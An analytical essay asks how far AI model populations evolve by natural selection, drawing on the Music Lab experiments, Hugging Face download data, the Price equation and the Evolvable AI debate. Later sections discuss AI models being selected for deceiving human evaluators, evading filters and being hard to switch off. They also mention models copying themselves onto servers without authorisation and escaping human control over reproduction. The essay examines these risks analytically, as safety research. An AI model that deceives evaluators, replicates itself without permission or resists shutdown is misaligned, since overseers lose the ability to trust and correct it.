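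Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned participants to two conditions. In the independent condition, people saw only the names of bands and songs. In the social influence condition, they also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second condition into eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. Every world had the same songs and the same kind of audience, so differences between worlds had to come from chance and copying.

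They ran the experiment twice. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In experiment 2, people in the social influence condition saw them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

A song's share of downloads in the independent condition served as the measure of its quality, meaning its appeal to this audience when nobody could copy. For inequality, Salganik and colleagues used the Gini coefficient:

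G = average difference in share between two songs ÷ (2 × average share)

The researchers measured inequality between songs with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs do equally well and close to 1 when one song gets everything. They measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share of downloads between two worlds. For example, if a song had 2 percent of downloads in one world, 5 percent in another and 11 percent in a third, the differences would be 3, 6 and 9 points, and its unpredictability would be their average, 6 points. Because there was only one independent world, they split its participants into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves.

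In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight social worlds than in the independent one, and it was less predictable. Both effects were stronger in experiment 2. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs varied most in market share, and the middling ones in rank.

Quality still affected success when listeners copied each other. In experiment 2, the curve relating quality to success bent upwards more strongly, so the best songs gained disproportionately on average, though any one of them might do poorly in a particular world. Copying can therefore strengthen the average reward for a good trait while making each outcome less certain. In a population that evolves over many generations, the average reward drives selection and the uncertainty adds drift.

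*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, showed people inverted popularity rankings, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits, and let them continue downloading. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

It is hard to know how strongly these results apply to AI. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and the media add to it, than in their study, where participants could take part only once and couldn't share opinions. But choosing a free song is a matter of taste, and a bad choice has no consequences. Programmers, who soon notice broken code, will probably copy others' choices less than people who can't easily judge a model's answers or who must choose among thousands of unfamiliar models.

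### Why history would have to run again

Outside the laboratory, as Salganik and colleagues point out, people only ever observe one history. Suppose someone could restart the AI market in November 2022 a hundred times and record each model's success every time. The differences in success would then divide into two parts:

total variance = variance between the models' average results + average variance of each model's results across runs

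The second part is luck, including luck that copying has amplified. With only one run, nobody can separate the two parts or tell a model that won by a narrow accident from one that would have won every time.

Even this experiment would not isolate S, because the first part includes everything that stays the same from run to run. Microsoft would own Windows in all hundred histories, so Copilot's placement would count as a stable cause of success along with its weights. The Music Lab avoided this problem by using unknown bands on a neutral website. To separate weights from placement in AI, the companies would also have to exchange weights in some of the runs.

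Comparing national markets is a poor substitute for rerunning the same market, because news and software cross borders and the leading companies differ from country to country. A website that distributes models could run a better test by hiding download counts from a random half of its visitors, or by showing that half the models in a different order. Visitors would still have heard of the famous models elsewhere, but the experiment would show how much the counts or the order affect downloads.

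### Concentration on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the most suitable website for such an experiment. It is the main platform for sharing open-weight models and hosts more than two million of them. Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues (2026) write in *HugSelect* that such sites help people find models mainly through measures of popularity. This makes Hugging Face more like the ranked list in experiment 2 than the random grid.

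Downloads there are extremely concentrated, though published figures differ. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) reports that 0.0015 percent of models account for 95 percent of downloads. That would be only 30 out of two million models. The paper's website gives less than 0.15 percent, or up to 3,000 models. The smaller figure is probably a mistake, since 0.15 percent written as a decimal is 0.0015.

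*Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, found less concentration than either figure implies. The 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week, about 0.15 percent of those on the site, accounted for 49.6 percent of downloads. This share may be lower partly because the study counted at most one download per user per model per day, which reduced the effect of programs that fetch the same model repeatedly.

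Superior quality, fame and copying can all concentrate downloads, so the cause can't be identified from concentration alone. Changes in which companies lead are more informative. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40 to 60 percent of downloads. By 2025 their share was marginal, and DeepSeek and Qwen had 14 percent of the downloads of recent models. Concentration fell for several years and began to rise again in 2025. If popularity fed on itself without limit, the early leaders should have kept their position.

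The early favourites lost their lead partly because people began to want different kinds of model. Many of these favourites were models for classifying and searching text, and the first big change came after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion. A lead in one kind of model may be hard to lose but of little use once another kind becomes popular.

### Hidden gems

Kahana and colleagues compared two explanations for why downloads are concentrated on a few models. The "efficient discovery" hypothesis is that people have correctly identified the best models. The "information asymmetry" hypothesis is that better models exist, but people cannot reliably recognise them and so settle for familiar ones.

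To decide between these, the researchers looked for "hidden gems" among models that share an ancestor. A model is a hidden gem for a given task if it meets three conditions:

- Obscurity: it is outside the top 1 percent of its family by downloads.
- Excellence: it is in the top 1 percent by performance on the task.
- Dominance: it scores higher than every model in the top 1 percent by downloads.

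They tested over 2,000 models from four families, descended from Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most were fine-tunes that other people had made from the original. Models in the same family are nearly the same size and cost about the same to run, so price can't explain why people prefer one over another. Each model answered 2,500 questions, split equally among five tests of science, common sense, general knowledge, programming and mathematics.

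For every task, each model family contained rarely downloaded models that outperformed the popular ones. In the most striking case, a rarely downloaded version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.0 percent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while the best official version scored 83.2 percent. Kahana and colleagues conclude that their findings refute the idea that users efficiently discover the best models.

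### How much of the gems' advantage is real

The best score among hundreds is partly a lucky score. A model that would answer a proportion p of all possible questions correctly will score somewhat above or below p on a sample of n questions, with a typical error of

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a score of 83.2 percent on 500 questions, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. If several hundred models were all exactly as good as the official one, the luckiest would typically score about three standard errors, or roughly five points, above its true level. The table compares the actual gains with those expected from luck alone, given the number of models in each family.

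| Family | Gain in mathematics | Gain from luck alone | Gain on all five tests | Gain from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.5 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.4 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.1 | 6.3 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

The figures for luck are probably too high, because all the models answered the same questions, and so shared some of their good and bad luck, and because most were too weak to have any chance of beating the official version. Luck could still account for much of the gain in the two Qwen families, but it can't account for the gains in the Mistral family or the Llama model's score in mathematics.

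However, Nvidia had made that Llama model as a specialist in mathematics and had published its results on the same test. This example is good evidence that popularity doesn't follow performance on one task, but weak evidence that people lacked information, since many may have known about the model and had no use for a mathematics specialist. Answers in mathematics and programming also had to fit within 512 tokens, which could have penalised models that explain their reasoning at length.

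The official versions did well by a more forgiving standard. The next table uses the combined score on all five tests, and its last column shows how much of the possible improvement over a random pick someone would get by choosing the best official version.

| Family | Random model | Best official version | Best model found | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8 | 71.6 | 73.2 | 89% |
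| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.1 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1 | 71.3 | 74.7 | 77% |

In three of the four families, the popular choice captured most of the available benefit. It ranked about 30th of 650 models in the Qwen2.5-7B family and 41st of 617 in the Llama family. Under the definition of a gem, a single better model is enough to refute efficient discovery. The weaker hypothesis that people usually find something close to the best is consistent with the results in every family except Mistral.

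Finding a model that scores a few points higher also takes work. Kahana and colleagues developed a faster search, which gives every model a few questions, drops all but the best 100 and tests those more thoroughly. With an average of 50 questions per model, it reliably finds one of the top few. For the Llama family, the search requires about 31,000 answers and yields an average gain of 2.3 points over the official version. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain is 0.7 points. A company with one well-defined task might find this worthwhile, but most people would reasonably use the official version.

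Users may also want things the tests don't measure. Joonbakhsh and colleagues list reliability, security, licensing, maintenance and deployment effort among the things to consider when choosing a model. A known company is more likely than an unknown developer to fix problems and document its releases. Of the 24 gems (six categories in four families), 19 had no performance documentation, and three of the others reported results only for Southeast Asian languages. This supports the information asymmetry hypothesis, but it also means that the gems lacked something users value.

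### When popularity is a poor guide

Among less prominent models, popularity may be even less related to performance. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) used nearly 80,000 human annotations to help evaluate 500 models on Hugging Face that judge whether a text is positive or negative. They found that popularity doesn't necessarily correlate with performance. This task is fairly easy, so many of the models may be good enough for most people, in which case small differences in accuracy would have little effect on downloads.

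Kadasi and colleagues also found that about 80 percent of the models lacked detailed information about the model, its training and its evaluation, and that about 88 percent of authors overstated their model's performance. People who can't trust the documentation have a good reason to copy others, but copying adds no information. If ten thousand users copy a hundred who tested a model, the download count reflects only a hundred judgments, and it reflects none if the first hundred chose the model by accident instead of testing it.

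Neither study establishes how much of the concentration comes from such copying. An official release starts with a company's announcement, its reputation and often heavy press coverage, so it would probably be the most popular model in its family however chance events turned out. These advantages are extrinsic to the model, but they are hardly luck. Luck is more likely to decide which of several similar, unofficial fine-tunes becomes popular.

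### What random copying would look like

When researchers can't rerun history, they can work out what pure copying would produce and compare it with the record. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan did this in *Random drift and culture change* (2004), using a neutral model borrowed from genetics, in which no variant has any advantage over another.

The model has N individuals, each with one variant, such as a first name or a pottery design. At each step, N new individuals replace them. Each newcomer invents a new variant with probability μ and otherwise copies a random member of the previous generation. A variant with a share p of the population therefore has an expected share of

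(1 − μ) × p

in the next generation. Popular variants get more copies, but only in proportion to the popularity they already have. Apart from the small loss to new inventions, each is as likely to gain share as to lose it.

A few variants still become very popular. The proportion of variants that reach a popularity v roughly follows a power law, C ÷ v^α, in which most variants are rare and a handful are thousands of times more common. The exponent α, which sets how quickly that proportion falls as v rises, depends on the product of N and μ. New variants keep appearing and old favourites eventually lose their popularity, but nobody can predict which newcomers will succeed. Among variants that appeared at about the same time, the average share stays level while the spread between them grows.

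Bentley and colleagues found that this model fitted the popularity of American first names and of pottery designs from a German valley about 7,000 years ago. It fitted patent citations less well. These also followed a power law, but with an exponent too high for the simulations to reproduce, perhaps because patent offices require inventors to cite relevant work.

Paid AI models don't fit the neutral pattern. On OpenRouter, new frontier versions peak within weeks and then lose share quickly and predictably. With so many customers, random copying would hardly change a version's share that quickly, and a version that began with a few users would take far longer to reach the top.

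### Why a good fit proves little

A population, such as that of dog breeds, can match the neutral model's distribution even if traits matter. *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds* (Herzog, Bentley and Hahn, 2004) found that random drift explained the distribution of breeds' popularity in the United States in each of the previous 50 years, apart from large changes in a few breeds. But *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (Newberry and Plotkin, 2021) tracked each breed's registrations from year to year and found that the rarest breeds grew by 16 percent a year on average, while the most common ones slowly declined. In a neutral population, both would have had the same average growth.

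Newberry and Plotkin group variants by current popularity and estimate the average growth rate of each group. Using the names of 245 million Americans, they found that names given to about one baby in 10,000 grew by 1.4 percent a year, while those given to more than one in 100 shrank by 1.6 percent. Patterns were similar in France, Norway and the Netherlands. Earlier studies of how popularity was distributed could not reject neutrality for names, but Newberry and Plotkin rejected it easily.

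They also found that a trait of the names mattered, because biblical names did better than others at every level of popularity. Biblical names made up nearly 40 percent of the most common names but only 2 percent of the rarest. A power law for all names together would not reveal that advantage. *You Name It* similarly finds that Norwegian surnames, which people mostly inherit, follow drift quite well, but first names, which parents choose, don't.

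Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that geneticists have often struggled to tell neutral models from models with selection. If a changing environment keeps favouring different variants, the results can look random. They add that neutrality applies only to the variants people observe. Parents, for example, may have no preference among the names in use but still reject a great many other possible names. Similarly, selection could keep bad AI models from joining the leaders, while luck determines which of the leaders rise and fall.

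Evidence against neutrality isn't necessarily evidence that quality drives popularity. Newberry and Plotkin reproduced the booms and busts of dog breeds by assuming that owners like new breeds and that the appeal fades by about 1 percent a year. Novelty may also explain part of the turnover among AI versions.

The same method could test for copying on Hugging Face, using the weekly records behind *Economies of Open Intelligence*. If popular models grow faster in percentage terms than obscure ones, popularity is feeding on itself. Researchers could then compare models with high and low benchmark scores at the same level of popularity, as Newberry and Plotkin did with biblical names. Faster growth among the high scorers would be evidence that traits matter, although better models may also come from better-known developers. Researchers would first have to remove automated downloads from the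 data. The program vLLM, which runs language models, downloads a small old model called OPT-125M in its routine software tests, so the model's download count stays high although hardly anyone uses it.

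## Whether weak dependence on traits makes AI populations marginally Darwinian

Suppose that placement, fame and luck do account for most of the differences in success among AI models. The case against expecting natural selection to shape the models then has three premises:

1. The success of AI models depends mostly on extrinsic factors.
2. A population whose members succeed mostly for extrinsic reasons is only marginally Darwinian.
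3. Predictions drawn from paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, such as animals, don't carry over to marginal ones.

If all three premises are true, the selfishness of animals is little reason to expect selfish AI. The evidence supports the first premise better for assistants that come with a phone than for models that programmers choose. The second comes from Godfrey-Smith's dimension S, the degree to which differences in reproduction depend on the members' own traits, and Boudry and Friederich argue for something close to the third. But even if extrinsic factors dominate, selection may not be weak, and even if it is weak, some predictions may still hold.

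### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Suppose a model makes up a share q of this generation, and a share q′ of the next generation descends from it. Its relative fitness is w = q′ ÷ q, so a model with a relative fitness of 2 doubles its share. Let z be the amount of the trait it has. If descendants have exactly as much of the trait as their ancestors, then

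change in the average = sum of q′z − sum of qz = sum of q(w − 1)z = Cov(w, z)

The last step works because relative fitness always averages 1. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when models with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants. Suppose two models are equally common, and one flatters its users (z = 1) while the other doesn't (z = 0). If 60 percent of the next generation descends from the flatterer, the relative fitnesses are 1.2 and 0.8, the covariance is 0.1, and the average of z rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

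Real descendants differ from their ancestors, so the full equation has a second term for changes during transmission. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, identifies the first term with selection and the second with everything else. If a developer trains each version to flatter less than the last, the resulting change in average flattery belongs to the second term. The definitions are loose enough for AI because a descendant can have several ancestors, each with a fraction of the credit. This suits a model fine-tuned from one model and distilled from another. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* notes that the equation also covers learning and culture.

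Frank reports that Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield call the equation the equivalent of a tautology, and that Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than the other side. Frank agrees that it is true by definition, but thinks separating selection from other causes of change is useful. The critics are right that the equation can't be used to find out how strongly any trait of an AI model affects its success, but it can be used to work out what follows if the effect is weak.

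### Luck that has nothing to do with traits

Suppose a model's relative fitness is

w = 1 + 0.2 × trait + luck

where the trait and the luck both average zero, both have a standard deviation of 1, and have nothing to do with each other. The variance of fitness is then 0.2² + 1 = 1.04. The trait accounts for 0.04 of it, or about 4 percent, so by that measure S is very low. Yet the covariance between fitness and the trait is

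Cov(w, trait) = 0.2 × Var(trait) + Cov(luck, trait) = 0.2 + Cov(luck, trait)

Luck is unrelated to the trait, so the last term is zero on average. The expected change is 0.2 standard deviations per generation, the same as without luck.

Luck does add noise, because in any one generation the luckiest models may happen to have more or less of the trait than the others. If chance decides only which model gets which piece of luck, the typical size of this accident is

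noise = (standard deviation of luck) ÷ √(N − 1)

where N is the number of models. The noise is about 0.33 with ten models and 0.01 with ten thousand. If luck is independent in each generation and new variation keeps the trait's spread the same, the expected change grows with the number of generations but the noise grows only with its square root. The table shows how long the expected change takes to reach twice the noise, for this trait and for one with a twentieth of its effect.

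| Number of models | Noise per generation | Chance that the average falls in one generation (effect 0.2) | Generations needed, effect 0.2 | Generations needed, effect 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 27% | 11 | 4,400 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2% | 1 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | Almost none | 1 | 4 |

Population size therefore matters as much as S. Tripling the luck cuts the trait's share of the variance from about 4 percent to 0.4 percent, but having nine times as many models cancels out the extra noise. Selection would act more reliably on ten thousand models with the lower share than on ten models with the higher one. Yet population size isn't among the five dimensions O'Connor lists for Godfrey-Smith's space.

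AI has both large and small populations. Hugging Face hosts more than two million open-weight models, but ten versions earn most of the revenue on OpenRouter in a typical week. A large population can also behave like a small one, because one piece of luck often helps many models at once. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, shows that if the successes of copies of the same type have a correlation of ρ, a very large number of copies counts as only 1 ÷ ρ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, ten thousand copies count as about ten. If a million phones run the same assistant because of one contract, they count as roughly one independent copy.

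Luck can even strengthen selection. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* (Rice, 2008) gives an example with two individuals, only one of which has a certain trait. The one without the trait leaves 0 or 1 descendants with equal probability, and the one with it leaves 1 or 2. In a huge population split evenly between these types, the trait's share would rise from 1/2 to 3/4, a gain of 6/24. With only the two individuals, the average gain over the four possible outcomes is 7/24. The gain is larger because selection has its greatest effect when the whole population leaves few descendants. The worked example leaves out this effect by fixing relative fitness directly. The effect fades as populations grow.

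A trait can also matter by making success more or less erratic. In Frank's example, one individual has two offspring who each have two, giving four grandchildren. Another has three offspring who each have one, giving three grandchildren, although the average of three and one is also two. Similarly, a reckless AI model that alternates between large successes and scandals could become less common relative to a steady one with the same average success.

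### Two ways for S to be low

The second premise does not hold in general, because a trait can spread steadily even if it accounts for little of the difference in success. S can be low because traits have no effect, or because larger extrinsic differences obscure their effect. Selection stops only in the first case.

No improvement in a liver cell can get its descendants into the next generation of animals. An AI model in a poor position can still benefit from improvement. On OpenRouter, a more capable version gains a great deal of use, even if a famous developer's version gains more. Dennett writes that selection is as good as random when S, the degree to which success depends on intrinsic traits, is very low. This is true of liver cells, but it doesn't follow for a market in which quality explains only a modest part of success.

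A narrower version of the premise holds. Complex adaptations build up from many small improvements, which are the most easily lost to chance. With ten models and independent luck, a trait with an effect of 0.01 would need more than four thousand generations to emerge clearly. So the leading models could evolve towards one or two strongly rewarded traits, such as skill at programming, but would have little chance of evolving anything that required a long series of slight advantages. That would make them marginal in Godfrey-Smith's sense, since his paradigm cases are populations that can build complex adaptations.

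### Traits that ride on a well-placed model

Placement is unlikely to be completely uncorrelated with traits, especially when only a few models have it. Suppose ten models are equally common and one of them flatters its users. Its owner signs a contract with a phone maker, and 40 percent of the next generation descends from that model. The share of models that flatter rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The covariance between flattery and relative reproductive success is therefore 0.3, as the Price equation requires, even though the owner didn't win the contract because of flattery.

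When a contract spreads a flattering model for reasons unrelated to its flattery, flattery becomes more common without being selected in any useful sense. Rice reserves the word "selection" for differences in expected reproduction that traits cause, and flattery didn't cause this one. The next contract might go to a blunt model and spread bluntness just as far, so such accidents can't keep improving anything in one direction. Someone who considers AI a marginal case would call this drift.

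That answer works if traits are paired with placement by accident, but less well if the companies with the best distribution tend to build the same kind of model. A firm that sells to billions of people has reasons to make its assistant inoffensive, and a firm that relies on advertising has reasons to make it hard to stop using. The same traits would then repeatedly get good placement and spread consistently, but the owners' interests would determine which traits spread, rather than any advantage the traits gave the models.

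### Placement that models inherit

A new version of Gemini takes over the phones, search pages and brand of the version before it. Similarly, foxes that hold the best valley can pass it to their young, and their family may grow for generations without better genes than its neighbours. In the Price equation, z can be any measurable property, including a place on a phone's home screen. That place varies, passes from version to version and greatly affects success, so it meets Lewontin's conditions as well as any trait does.

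But in that case the placement is what spreads. Swapping the weights of two models would not move the placement, just as swapping the foxes would not move the valley. Inherited placement also weakens selection more than ordinary luck does, because it doesn't average out over time. If the same models are lucky in every generation, the noise grows as fast as the expected change, so waiting longer doesn't make the trait's effect clearer. With ten models and an effect of 0.2, the expected change from the trait would stay at roughly 0.6 times the noise however many generations passed. This is the best argument for calling AI populations marginally Darwinian, because real placements often last for years.

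Success can still change the traits of later models. Rice's equation has a term, absent from Price's, for the direct effect of a parent's success on its offspring's traits. A well-placed AI model earns money and may collect data, and its developer can use both to train a better successor. Lucky placement can thus make the successor more capable, and that capability is a property of the weights that would survive a swap. It is uncertain how often this happens. Search data seem to have improved Google's results only slightly, but revenue pays for computing power, which certainly helps to train better models.

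### Selection among developers

The cells of a body are well adapted despite low S among them. A liver cell breaks down poisons and stores sugar because animals with better livers left more descendants. Selection among whole animals shaped the cell's traits, although selection among the cells was weak. Similarly, weak selection among model versions could coexist with strong selection among developers, and the surviving developers' practices would shape their models. If developers who train their models to hold users' attention outgrow the others, such models will become common even if no user switches from one version to another.

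It is difficult to treat developers as a Darwinian population because they rarely reproduce, and Godfrey-Smith doesn't count culling alone as full natural selection. By contrast, *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* defines Darwinian evolution as a change in the distribution of variation caused by fitness-affecting interactions with the environment, and uses simulations to show that this can happen among things that never reproduce. Developers fit that definition fairly well.

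Even on the broader definition, AI populations seem only marginally Darwinian. Zhang and colleagues found only 41 developers on OpenRouter over nearly three years, and a handful earned most of the money. A population that small, with few complete turnovers, is near the noisy end of the table. Developers still become more alike by copying what works for their rivals. This can spread a profitable habit through the whole industry within months, without any company failing or many generations passing. Because the imitation is deliberate, animal evolution is a poor guide to its results.

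### Traits that win over distributors and users

Distributors may choose models for their traits, as Apple says it did when it picked Gemini. Users who never choose a model also affect its successors if developers train on their ratings, as OpenAI does when it adjusts GPT-5's router. In such cases traits affect success through the extrinsic factor, so it would be a mistake to count all of that factor's influence against S.

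In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even if firms select for docility, online platforms may later select for engagement or the ability to get past filters, and attackers may select for skill at attacking. This later selection could bring back "selfish" traits that the firms had removed. Boudry, who quotes this argument in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts that this could do harm but compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. He attributes the harm to what people want, not to blind evolution.

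The comparison with cigarettes concerns who selects, so it doesn't show that S is low. A stronger argument for the marginal verdict is that few decisions are involved. Apple's choice was a single decision among a few candidates, and even a dozen such choices would be a small sample, in which the winners will differ from the losers in many ways that nobody considered. Training on user ratings is harder to dismiss, because it combines millions of small judgments. If people tend to rate flattering answers more highly, that preference can influence every new version even if nobody switches assistants.

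### Which predictions carry over

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's argument changes meaning partway through. It starts from Lewontin's minimal conditions, which dog breeding also meets, and ends with selfishness and a hunger for dominance, traits that Boudry and Friederich attribute to blind selection in the wild. Meek dogs and ruthless wolves both come from populations that meet the conditions, so knowing that AIs meet them wouldn't let us predict whether AIs will be meek or ruthless.

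This is a good objection to inferring selfishness from the conditions alone, but the third premise is broader and assumes that all predictions depend on the same kind of evolution. AI models would need cumulative selection to develop an elaborate, unplanned strategy for protecting their own existence, so that prediction does lose support if AI is a marginal case. But an existing tendency can become more common just by covarying with success. Many of the behaviours that worry Hendrycks need only this simpler process, such as appearing more useful than one is or being awkward to switch off. Training could produce the first examples, and ordinary commercial success could then make them more common.

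Selfish behaviour needn't be complicated either. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research press release on the work of Müller and colleagues, points out that the rabies virus evolved to manipulate mammals without any intelligence. But for a very long time, that virus spread through its own effects on its hosts. The example shows that selection doesn't require intelligence, but not whether selfishness evolves when a model's success depends on a company's contract with a phone maker.

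### What would make success depend more on traits

S would rise if people could compare and replace models more easily, for instance if AI agents chose the best model for each task on their users' behalf. It would rise much further if models spread without companies distributing them. A program that copies itself onto other people's servers must find machines, get into them and avoid removal without the help of a brand or a default, so its success depends largely on its own abilities.

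This is the ecosystem scenario in *Evolvable AI*, where people no longer set the criteria or control reproduction. According to the abstract, reprinted on the website The Living Library, selfish replication there reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One of the paper's examples is Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry writes that parasites evolved in Tierra, followed by parasites of the parasites. The programs had no owners or advertising, so their success depended heavily on their own code and on the programs around them.

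A population can have high S and remain under human control. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a research system that picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think such systems are getting closer to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees because people chose the two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot, that largely determine which agents reproduce. Boudry seems right that people are in control, but an agent's own code determines its scores, so this small laboratory population has a higher S than the commercial market.

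The dispute then depends on whether control can last. Farmers bred animals for milk, wool or colour, which have little to do with how easy the animals are to control. Müller and colleagues argue that AI differs because developers breed it for cognitive capacity, which could help it escape. They add that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control.

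Chess is a weak comparison because skill at chess, unlike skill at programming, gives a program no means of copying itself. In an experiment that Müller and colleagues cite in their reply, language models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability didn't come from evolution, but it removes one barrier to the ecosystem scenario, and customers pay developers to keep improving the skills behind it.

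Müller and colleagues also object that open-weight models have no central breeder. Hobbyists, companies and attackers all copy and modify them, which looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from many people with different aims, and that this variety makes it less likely that one selfish type will win everywhere. In the Price equation, opposite preferences in different parts of the market cancel out in the overall covariance, but preferences that most people share, such as a liking for praise, do not.

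Boudry expects that AI systems would be very hard to eradicate if they escaped, but not catastrophic. His precedent is computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with antivirus software for decades without either side winning for good. But Boudry's own paper with Friederich lists most computer viruses as marginal cases because they reproduce without any source of variation, so their record is only weak evidence about programs that would keep changing.

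In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful but say regulators can't act on it without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both a model and the whole system around it. Such an assessment could naturally include how far a copy's spread depends on its own behaviour, which sales figures can't measure.

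### When AI systems design their successors

A mathematical model from 2026 examines what could happen if AI systems designed their own descendants while people controlled the resources. It replaces random mutation with a tree of possible programs. Each program n has a fitness f(n), which sets how much it reproduces, and a probability Q(m, n) that it designs program m. The amount of m in the next generation is

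amount of m = sum over all programs n of Q(m, n) × f(n) × amount of n

Fitness doesn't have to rise under this rule, because a successful program may design worse successors. It does rise under η-locking, the condition that every program has at least a small probability η of producing a locked copy, which only copies itself. Good designs then never disappear. If fitness also has an upper limit, almost the whole population eventually comes close to the highest fitness of any reachable program.

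The result on deception needs two further assumptions. One is that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deceiving human evaluators

The other is that the two parts evolve independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. Since total fitness approaches its maximum, each part must approach its own maximum. Selection therefore produces programs that are as capable as possible and as good as possible at whatever deception people reward. Suppose locked honest programs have a fitness of 1 and equally capable deceptive ones have 1.05. If the two groups started out equal in number, the deceptive programs would make up 92 percent of the population after fifty generations.

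The mathematics is sound, but the assumptions determine much of the conclusion. A program's fitness depends only on the program, so S is as high as it can be and luck plays no part. Luck of the size in the earlier example would hardly matter among ten thousand programs, but among ten, the same 5 percent advantage would need roughly 700 generations to stand out from the noise. The model also leaves out strategic interaction among AIs and doesn't let designs merge or borrow parts from one another, as real developers' designs constantly do.

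The assumption that deception helps a model spread is more controversial. In Boudry's view, a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone, and developers who notice deception train against it in the next version. The claim about propagation seems too strong, because developers learn from what users and testers prefer, and an answer that only looks right can win their approval. The claim about training is plausible for deception that developers can detect. In the mathematical model, a penalty for detected deception would make it unfit, and the population would move towards whichever strategy was then most successful, which could be honesty or undetected deception, depending on how good the detection is.

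One remedy in the model is to use automatic tests, without human judgment, to decide which programs reproduce. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing from misleading people. A developer could use such tests when choosing which system to build on. This would be much harder in a market, where success largely means persuading people to use a product.

### Why marginal populations can still be dangerous

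If AI models are only marginally Darwinian, evolution is a weaker reason to expect selfish AI, but that doesn't mean AI will be safe. Weak selection is also less effective at removing harmful traits. Frank explains that when chance outweighs any advantage, a type's probability of eventually taking over the population equals its current share. If one model in ten has a dangerous flaw and only luck determines which models spread, the flaw has a 10 percent chance of becoming universal. That chance would be close to zero if customers reliably abandoned models with the flaw.

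Designers can also put a trait into every new model without selection. This change belongs to the second term of the Price equation, which S doesn't affect. For example, a company that trains its assistant to keep people talking can make that trait as common as it wants. Training can also produce traits that nobody intended, and a developer with a secure position can deliver them to hundreds of millions of people in one update. Users are less able to stop this when their choices matter less.

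A population can also stop being marginal. Body cells are a marginal population, but a cancer cell multiplies because of its own mutations, and selection then favours whichever of its descendants grow fastest, even though none of them will outlive the body.
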